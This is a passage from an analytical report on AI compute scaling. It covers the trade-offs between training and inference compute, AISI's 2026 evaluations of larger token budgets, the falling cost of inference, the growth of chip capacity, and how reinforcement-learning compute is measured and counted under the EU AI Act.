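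Any fixed ratio is also unlikely to hold over 4 OOMs. Jones's largest search for a given network was 512 times the smallest, a range of 2.7 OOMs. Epoch AI says the trade-off often works over a few OOMs, with diminishing returns beyond that. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that even combining techniques would usually save no more than 2 to 3 OOMs of training compute, unless answers were easy to check.

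OpenAI soon reached an increase of that size, though across different models. According to Forethought, o3 used up to 10,000 times as much compute on the ARC-AGI puzzles as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Scores rose from around 10% for the weakest models in the comparison to between 76% and 88% for o3. However, o3 was also better trained, so the result does not show how much 4 OOMs more inference compute would improve a single model.

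### What larger budgets achieved in 2026

The best evidence on current models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The five benchmarks outside cybersecurity used six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made five attempts at every task under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the software reported whether each submitted answer was correct, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and software summarised earlier work when the text grew too long.

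The table compares average scores at the full budget with scores at the budget that published evaluations typically use. Where published budgets vary, it uses the highest one as the baseline. The last column shows the gain divided by the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget tested | Increase | Average gain | Gain per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M tokens | 10M | 1.0 OOM | 11.7 points | 12 points |
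| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5M | 1.9 OOMs | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M | 10M | 0.14 OOM | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M | 30M | 0.27 OOM | 0.3 point | 1 point |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10M | 2.8 OOMs | 0.3 point | 0.1 point |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above typical levels adds little to performance on the two software benchmarks. For TerminalBench, that conclusion partly reflects how little the budget grew. Its gain per OOM is close to FrontierMath's, although the short range makes this figure uncertain. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, starts from a lower budget and reports that raising it from 1 million to 10 million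 tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

The FrontierMath result is fragile for a different reason. The test used only 12 problems, so an average gain of 11.7 points means models solved between one and two more problems. Results also varied widely between models.

The evidence is stronger for cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that success rates rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks had no successful attempt until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models levelled off sooner, but those released since November 2025 could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

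AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on longer attacks in two simulated networks and found the same logarithmic relation, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues ran five models, a partly different set, on one of these simulations, a 32-step attack on a company network, and two of them did level off within 100 million tokens. The older of the two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newer one, Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

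AISI also converted its cybersecurity results into task length. The best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. Twenty times as many tokens therefore increased task length about sevenfold. Newer models gained more from the larger budget, so the trend in task length over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

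These results give a way to check Aschenbrenner's conversion of tokens into working time. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, which is 120,000 tokens at 100 tokens a minute. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, 250 times as many. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because AISI's totals include the text a model reads, often repeatedly, while Aschenbrenner counted only its thoughts. Even so, agents have needed tens of millions of tokens on tasks of this kind to do less than a week of human work, whereas Aschenbrenner expected millions to be enough for months of work.

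### Where extra inference stops helping

On many tasks, models start repeating answers before they use up their token budget. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when a model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of unsuccessful attempts ended this way, and a larger budget would not have changed the outcome. All six models levelled off on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens.

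The point at which one generation of models stops improving with more inference compute is weak evidence of where the next will stop. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept gaining at larger budgets. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every half-year period, but the number of tokens used to reach the best score generally grew over time.

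A more persistent limit applies when answers are hard to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised scores by 25 points when they were told whether each one was right, but by only 9 points when they were not. Even the 9-point figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct, including one that the model later abandoned. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

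Running several separate attempts also helps users only if something can pick out the better answer. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts instead of using them all on one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, the share of conversations with at least one answer above the median score rose from 50% to 78%. A small pilot suggested that a language model can do much of the selection on some benchmarks. For FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget was in the millions of tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress.

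Longer reasoning can make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote very easy questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code. The answer was always two. With the statements about probability, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time with long reasoning. The written reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

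Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. In the first test, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the second, they let the model choose and compared its shorter and longer responses to the same question. Opus 4 became less accurate as its reasoning got longer in both tests. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on questions with five distractions fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the second test. That test cannot show that length caused the errors, because a model may also write more when it is already confused. The questions were designed to produce this failure, and the study found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. These results are evidence that extra inference compute can reduce accuracy, but not that this is common.

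### Whether one ratio can serve for all tasks

A single ratio can't describe all these tasks. AISI's tests did not vary training compute in a controlled way, so they measure only b, the gain from inference. That gain ranges from about 12 points per OOM on FrontierMath to about 0.1 on HealthBench. For the ratio a/b to be the same on both, a, the gain from training, would also have to be about a hundred times larger on FrontierMath, and there is no evidence of such a difference. Where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, b is negative, and adding more reasoning cannot replace training compute.

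The ratio can also depend on the model. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one had used about nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that on SciCode, a programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. With only two models and a few reasoning settings, the exact numbers mean little, but the SciCode result suggests a problem with formulas like Forethought's, which add the two kinds of compute as separate terms, so that an OOM of inference counts the same for every model. On hard tasks, extra training may increase how much a model gains from extra tokens, in which case a small model could not catch up just by using more of them.

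A forecaster can still use a ratio under the conditions in which it was estimated. For mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, where software can check much of the work, a range of 1.2 to 2 is reasonable over the first 2 or 3 OOMs of additional inference. The low end comes mainly from Hex and the high end from repeated sampling, so there is no good reason to prefer any one value in the range. For work that is hard to check, the HealthBench results support adding little or nothing to the total for longer reasoning.

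## What more inference costs, and how fast the cost falls

A trade-off ratio between training and inference compute doesn't account for how often a developer pays for each. The developer pays for training once, but pays for inference every time the model answers. As a model gains users, an extra order of magnitude (OOM) of training therefore costs less per answer, while the cost per answer of an extra OOM of inference stays the same.

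### Thirty times the tokens for 1% more training

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning (RL) added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Their headline scores, however, depended on chains of thought about 30 times as long.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training a model, which then gives 10 billion answers at 1 cent of inference each. The reasoning version costs 1% more to train and uses 30 times as many tokens per answer:

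| | Original model | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $100 million | $101 million |
| Inference for 10 billion answers | $100 million | $3,000 million |
| Total | $200 million | $3,101 million |
| Total per answer | 2 cents | 31 cents |

If the number of answers then grows tenfold, the training cost per answer falls from 1 cent to a tenth of a cent, but each answer still costs 30 cents in inference. The average inference cost could be lower than in this example, because a company can use long reasoning only for the questions that need it.

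The developer could instead have bought the improvement with more pretraining. At a trade-off ratio of 1.5, 30 times the inference is worth about ten times the pretraining, which here would cost $1 billion. The resulting model would also be larger, and so might cost more to run. If it cost 3 cents per answer, longer reasoning would be cheaper overall for up to about 3.3 billion answers, and more pretraining would be cheaper beyond that.

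### Ord's argument for a lasting burden

Ord, who also wrote Forethought's essays on inference scaling, thinks the recurring cost of inference will slow AI progress for a long time. In his view, RL helped mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of thought, so a developer that pays for more RL must also pay for more inference to get most of the benefit. He expects further large increases in RL to become too expensive, which would leave inference as the main kind of compute that can still grow. He writes that developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, and that more usage can't offset a higher cost per use.

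Ord took an extreme case from OpenAI's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, and Ord noted that an untrained person could solve one for $3.

The $3,000 figure for the high-compute version of o3 was an estimate. ARC Prize later raised its estimate for the low-compute version from $20 to $200 per puzzle, after noticing that OpenAI charged ten times the assumed rate for o1-pro, a weaker model. Ord presumes that the cost of the high-compute version rose in proportion, to $30,000.

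Ord expected such costs to fall. He assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a task about threefold a year and that the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the cost of a task falls about fourfold a year. At that rate a 1,000-fold reduction takes five years, so he read o3's result as a preview of what would be affordable around 2030.

### What METR's tasks cost to run

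Ord next looked for the same pattern in agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He proposed taking a task at a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and dividing the task's cost by its length to get an hourly rate. A two-hour task that costs $26, for example, has an hourly rate of $13, which a buyer can compare with an engineer's pay.

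METR's total spending is a poor measure of how much a result needed to cost, because METR lets each model run until its performance stops improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord therefore used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the amount it may spend per task. At low budgets, doubling the spending more than doubles the time horizon. Returns then diminish until the curve is nearly flat. Ord called the point with the lowest hourly rate the model's sweet spot. He placed its saturation point where 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

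He put a human software engineer at $120 an hour. The models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3 at their sweet spots, but cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour at the start of its plateau, and GPT-5 rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's rate, on tasks it failed half the time.

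Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend came from unsustainable spending, and practical use of agents would keep falling further behind the trend.

The evidence is weaker than that. The sample was small, and Ord himself was puzzled by how expensive OpenAI's models looked. METR had apparently estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, so their true costs could be several times lower. Much of the upward pattern comes from those two models.

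### Spending more per task or doing larger tasks

More generally, whether a rising inference bill is a burden depends partly on what a person would cost for the same work. For example, if an engineer costs $120 an hour, an older model that does a one-hour job for $3 costs 2.5% as much as the engineer. A newer model that does an eight-hour job for $24 uses eight times as much inference, but it also costs 2.5% as much as the engineer. If a model needed $120 of inference to finish a two-hour job, its cost would rise to half the engineer's.

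Only the second change brings the model closer to being too expensive to use. In the first, the cost grows with the amount of work done, and a buyer who would have paid for eight hours of an engineer's time has no reason to object. Token counts rise in both cases, but cost as a share of human cost rises only in the second, so it is the better test of whether progress is becoming unaffordable. By this test the ARC-AGI result looks very bad, since o3 cost a thousand times the human price for a puzzle that had not become any larger.

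In METR's run data, by contrast, successful attempts at tasks near a leading model's 50% time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that share has not risen as time horizons have grown. If a success counts only when it costs less than 1/32 of what a human would, the time horizon still doubles about every three months, almost as fast as with no cost limit.

These figures conflict with Ord's mainly because of how he calculated the hourly rate. METR's chart shows the spending limit for each task, and most successes cost much less. Raising the limit can lengthen the time horizon by allowing a few expensive successes on tasks of four hours or more, even if the horizon stays below two hours. Ord then divides the cost of a long task by the length of a shorter one. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but under his method, reaching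 a time horizon in that range takes a budget of over $10.

The 3% figure probably underestimates what a buyer would pay. It covers only successes, and models are more likely to succeed on tasks that are cheap for them. At a 50% success rate, a buyer would need two attempts on average, plus someone to check the results. The evidence that the figure has not trended upward is stronger than the evidence for the 3% itself.

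If the level is roughly right, though, spending per task could grow about 33-fold, or 1.5 OOMs, before an attempt cost as much as the person. Some buyers would pay more than that for speed or for work that nobody else can do. Developers can make this gain only once, unlike the growth in inference that comes with longer tasks. Aschenbrenner's 4 OOMs came mostly from longer tasks, because he converted tokens into working time at a constant rate per minute.

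### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) responds to Ord with a different argument. It accepts that new abilities often require expensive inference when they first appear, but points out that every model in his METR analysis was among the best available at its release. Comparing these models cannot show how the price of an ability changes after the first model achieves it.

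On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. It used nearly nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year, the low end of Epoch AI's very rough general trend of 5 to 10 times a year. At the high end, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

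The cost is falling for several reasons. Developers can train a smaller model on the written reasoning of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and get similar performance from fewer operations per token. They can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Cheaper chips and better software for running models lower the cost further. Epoch AI expects some of this to slow, because a model below a certain size may never make a good general agent. It also warns that distilled models tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so the measured fall in cost may be faster than the real one.

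*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a larger analysis from September, found a faster decline. It tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. A score of 75% cost 30 cents a question with o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for a few hundredths of a cent each. At 13-fold a year, the 1,000-fold reduction that Ord expected to take five years would take two years and eight months.

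Some AI buyers have saved less than this. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined about 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers with benchmark scores and found that the price per token, at constant quality, roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points). The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's and Roodman's results probably differ partly because Roodman looks for the cheapest model that can reach a score, while Zhu estimates how posted prices change across the market. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and leaving out those with signs of contamination (test questions that may have leaked into training data) moves it by 0.49 log points a year.

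The cost burden Ord describes is therefore real for anyone who uses the newest models at full length, but it may not last long for any one ability. If a model first does a job at ten times the human price, and the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it matches the human price in 12 to 17 months. For a forecast, this means a delay between when AI can do a job and when it is worth using for it.

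However, the falling cost should not be counted as a separate source of progress. Roodman's rate is 1.1 OOMs a year, and by Ord's figure, cheaper hardware accounts for only about 0.15 OOMs of that. Much of the rest comes from models that reach the same performance with less compute, which forecasters already record as algorithmic efficiency. Adding all 1.1 OOMs to Aschenbrenner's half an OOM a year for algorithms would count some of the same progress twice.

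### How much inference the chip supply allows

However efficient models become, they can only run on the chips that exist. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet appeared in the company's reported sales.

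The capacity to run agents grew an estimated 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, while the raw computing power of the installed chips grew only 2.6 times (Jason Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, November 2026). Raw power is a poor guide to this capacity because a model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters and a stored record of the preceding text from memory, so they often wait for data instead of calculating. The index behind the estimate therefore takes account of memory and the links between chips (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). Newer chips improved in both, as well as in arithmetic.

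A fixed share of this capacity can go into more tasks or into more inference for each task. In OOMs,

growth in inference per task = log₁₀(growth in capacity) − log₁₀(growth in the number of tasks).

The table applies this to three growth rates. The middle rate comes from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which modelled how fast the world's chips could serve a model of fixed size.

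| Growth in tasks per year | Capacity grows 4.6 times | Capacity grows 3.4 times | Capacity grows 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 OOM | 0.53 OOM | 0.40 OOM |
| 2 times | 0.36 OOM | 0.23 OOM | 0.10 OOM |
| 3 times | 0.19 OOM | 0.05 OOM | −0.08 OOM |
| 10 times | −0.34 OOM | −0.47 OOM | −0.60 OOM |

Even at the fastest rate, it would take six years for the average task to receive 4 OOMs more inference compute if the number of tasks stayed constant, and eleven years if that number doubled every year. A negative entry means the average task would receive less compute than the year before.

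Nobody publishes the number of tasks, but the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, has grown about tenfold a year. That growth includes both longer answers and more of them. If capacity grows 3.4 times a year, tokens can grow tenfold only if the average token takes about a third as much compute or if providers had spare chips. This comparison is uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows which models the tokens came from. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of computing capacity is likely. It expects the price of the largest models to rise while everyday users move to smaller ones, and notes that Anthropic has already reduced quotas at peak hours.

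These limits apply to the average task, and a company can give a few tasks far more compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, which is an OOM every three to four months. The supply of chips therefore does little to delay the first time an AI completes a very long task, though it can delay when millions of people have an AI doing such tasks. The leading laboratories' compute can also grow faster than the total supply for a few years if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production once they hold most of the world's AI compute. Speeding up production would be hard, with capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year.

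## How reinforcement-learning compute is measured and added to the total

The supply of chips limits training as well as inference, so how much further developers can scale reinforcement learning (RL) depends on how much of their training compute it already uses. Leading companies rarely publish that share. Outsiders estimate it from either the number of tokens the model generates during RL or the number of hours the chips ran. For DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented case, RL compute is about 0.3% of pretraining compute when estimated from tokens and 5.5% when estimated from chip hours.

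### Where an RL step spends compute

In each RL step, the model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. A checker scores the attempts, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running a program against tests. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

DeepSeek's method, which the company describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

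advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two are right (a reward of 1) and six are wrong (a reward of 0). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. The update makes the text of the right answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison, but the attempts still use as much compute as any others.

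Reinforcement learning compute can be estimated with the pretraining formula, roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, except that the model generates the tokens itself. Grading answers with a simple checker adds almost no compute, but some developers use a second language model as the grader, which adds more inference.

Epoch AI used this formula for Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters:

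90 steps × 64 problems × 8 attempts × 10,000 tokens ≈ 460 million tokens

6 × 14 billion parameters × 460 million tokens ≈ 4e19 FLOP

That is less than 0.01% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI read the average length of 10,000 tokens off a chart, so it is the least certain of these numbers, but it would have to be 100 times too low for the share to reach 1%.

### The revised figure for DeepSeek-R1

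Epoch AI estimated the RL compute for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, an Nvidia model, from the chip time used. Nvidia reported 140,000 hours on H100 chips for the RL stage. At 30% of the chips' peak speed, that comes to 1.5e23 FLOP, less than 1% of the pretraining compute of the Llama model Nvidia started from.

Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was much higher, at 6e23 FLOP, or about 20% of the pretraining compute of its base model, DeepSeek-V3. In early 2025, DeepSeek had not published the size of its RL batches, so Epoch AI used figures from the company's earlier work, 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each. Over 8,000 steps, with an average answer of 4,000 tokens, the model would have generated about 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, because generating long texts with V3's design takes an unusual amount of compute. It called the batch size the biggest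 source of uncertainty.

DeepSeek later published the real batch size in a revised version of its paper. The main RL run, which produced a preliminary model called R1-Zero, used 32 questions per step with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per step. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. The run lasted 10,400 steps, slightly longer than Epoch AI had thought. With Epoch AI's other assumptions unchanged, the model generated about 21 billion tokens, which took 6e21 FLOP, a hundredth of the original estimate. Adding the shorter run that followed, in proportion to its chip time, brings the total to about 1e22 FLOP, or 0.3% of V3's pretraining compute.

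Answers grew sharply towards the end of the run, so the average may have been longer than 4,000 tokens. But even if every answer had reached DeepSeek's maximum length, the R1-Zero run would have produced only 0.2 trillion tokens, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumed. The chip hours also rule out the old estimate. DeepSeek reports 147,000 hours on H800 chips for all the training that turned V3 into R1, including 5,000 hours to create fine-tuning data. Even at full 16-bit speed throughout, which no real training run achieves, those chips would have performed about 5e23 operations.

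R1 scored almost 7 points higher than V3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index after extra training that, by the corrected estimate, took well under 1% of V3's FLOP instead of 18%.

### FLOP and chip hours give different shares

V3's pretraining took about 2.66 million H800-hours, so R1's 147,000 hours amount to 5.5% of it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gives a similar proportion in money, $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model. The share is far higher in hours than in FLOP because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when a model generates text, whereas in pretraining they can process a whole text at once. R1-Zero's token count implies that the chips ran at only about 2% of their peak speed.

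Other estimates of this inefficiency vary widely. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining. For RL, they give 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix.

Both units are useful, but for different purposes. FLOP are the right unit for adding RL to a pretraining total, because the scaling laws for pretraining are also in FLOP. Chip hours are a better measure of what RL costs a developer, since a chip that is waiting for memory can't be used for anything else. Researchers who study RL often report only hours. For example, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a single training run of 100,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU is the type of chip most developers use for training.)

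### From o1 to Grok 4

When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart in which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI thinks the chart's compute axis, too, shows only RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored about 25% on AIME.

The chart gave no absolute numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million produced huge gains. Companies were working to increase it to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. Epoch AI concluded that RL training for o1, and probably o3, used less compute than the total for the largest training runs of the time, which was over 1e26 FLOP. It later wrote that RL was a small fraction of both models' training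 cost.

xAI claimed a much larger share for Grok 4, released in July 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company wrote that it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL "at pretraining scale", and its launch chart showed the same amount of compute for both stages. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said this was ten times as much RL compute as it had used for Grok 3.

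These claims are hard to reconcile with Elon Musk's statement, which R&D World reported, that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 3 to Grok 4. If the two models had about the same amount of pretraining, Grok 3's total compute was 1.1 times that amount and Grok 4's was twice it, so the total grew by a factor of only 1.8. Musk's figure makes more sense if it describes RL alone.

xAI also did not specify whether the two stages were equal in FLOP or in chip time. If they were equal in chip time, then the middle of each of Denain and Wu's ranges implies that RL performed between a seventh and two-fifths as many operations as pretraining. This makes Grok 4's total uncertain as well. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. If half of those hours went to pretraining at 30% of 16-bit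 peak speed and half to RL at 10%, the total would be about 1.8e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's dataset gives 5e26, nearly three times as much.

xAI's sixfold improvement in the compute efficiency of its training raises another counting problem. If that gain came on top of the tenfold increase in RL compute, effective RL compute grew 60-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If xAI had already included it in the tenfold figure, the growth was 1 OOM. Forecasters who count algorithmic efficiency separately for pretraining need to do the same for RL, but they have much less data to work with.

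### Evidence from 2026

RL's share of compute has clearly risen at some developers since Grok 4. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that 85% of the compute in its model Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL on top of an open model, or 5.7 times the compute in the base model. That ratio is an upper limit for RL because it includes other training too. The marketing agency Digital Applied says an earlier version, Composer 1.5, had already used more compute after pretraining than during it, and attributes this to a 20-fold increase in RL.

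Other developers still use very little compute for RL. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model designed mainly for Indian languages, lists 763 GPU-hours of RL. Continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an existing model, took about 35,000 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning took 17,000. RL was therefore 1.4% of the recorded time, and its share would be smaller if the original pretraining were included.

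We can't infer much about the leading laboratories from either example. Cursor specialises in programming, where software can check the answers, and it starts from a model that another company has already pretrained. The evidence for OpenAI is indirect. Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, write that the company used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, nearly all the growth in training compute across those models came after pretraining. This is consistent with RL making up a large share of training compute by late 2025, but it doesn't show how large.

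### Why early growth was almost free

When RL compute is a tiny part of training compute, a developer can multiply it by ten without noticeably increasing the total. If RL compute is s times pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10s)/(1 + s). The table sets pretraining compute at 1 and holds it constant.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in the total | In OOMs |
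|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times | 0.04 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times | 0.26 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times | 0.74 |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times | 0.96 |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds only 9% to the total, which a developer could free up by slightly shortening pretraining. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total to 5.5 times its previous level. A forecaster who looks only at the total would hardly see the first increase, even though it may have improved the model as much as the third. However much each increase improves the model, the compute required means that the early pace could not last. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord likewise attributes the rapid growth to a very low starting point and expects further increases of this kind to become impractical soon.

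Epoch AI had made the same point in May 2025, when RL compute was growing tenfold every few months and the compute of the largest training runs about fourfold a year. Since RL is part of training, its compute cannot grow faster than total training compute for long. Epoch AI expected RL to catch up with the largest runs within about a year if it was less than three OOMs behind, and then to slow to the fourfold rate. Another tenfold increase would then take about 20 months instead of four. If total compute grew only as fast as the computing power of new chips, which Epoch AI now puts at 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase would take two and a half years.

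The slowdown can be gradual, because a developer can hold pretraining constant and give all the new compute to RL. Suppose pretraining and RL each use 1 unit and the total budget grows from 2 to 8 in a year. RL can then grow sevenfold, from 1 to 7. The following year, the budget reaches 32 and RL reaches 31, so RL grows only 4.4 times. Reusing an old base model, as OpenAI reportedly did, leaves even more compute for RL, since the developer does not have to repeat pretraining.

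Epoch AI had used R1 as one of two models whose RL exceeded 1e23 FLOP, but by the corrected count only Llama-Nemotron Ultra did. Measured in FLOP, the correction puts RL further behind the largest runs and delays convergence. It affects the timing less than the FLOP count suggests, because the constraint on developers is chip time, and R1's RL already took 5.5% as much of that as pretraining. If RL grew tenfold every four months from there and pretraining fourfold a year, the two would take equal chip time in about six months.

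Epoch AI thought RL might slow earlier if developers ran short of suitable problems, or if the skills did not carry over from mathematics and code to work that is harder to check. It also thought progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed, if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains so far.

### Synthetic data, failed runs and experiments

All of these estimates leave out some of the compute that went into the model. Before starting RL, Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on reasoning text generated by DeepSeek's R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning text generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. Their small RL totals therefore depend partly on RL that DeepSeek and OpenAI had already done.

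Experiments are an even larger omission. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over one-year periods ending in 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. RL research follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, four times as many as its longest run.

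Omitting compute outside the final runs affects a growth forecast only if the final runs' share of the total changes. If final runs are always a tenth of the total, including everything else adds one OOM to every model and leaves the growth between models the same. If their share fell from 20% to 10%, a count of final runs would miss 0.3 OOM of growth in the developer's total compute.

A legal threshold applies to the absolute amount of training compute, so regulators have to decide what to include. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all compute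 that contributed to the model's capabilities, with certain exceptions.

| Use of compute | Counts towards 1e25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, including in RL | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a reward model that scores answers | No |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | No |
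| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |

The Commission counts discarded samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. DeepSeek built part of R1's fine-tuning data this way, generating several answers to each question and keeping only the correct ones. For the same reason, the attempts a model makes during RL should count, including the wrong ones.

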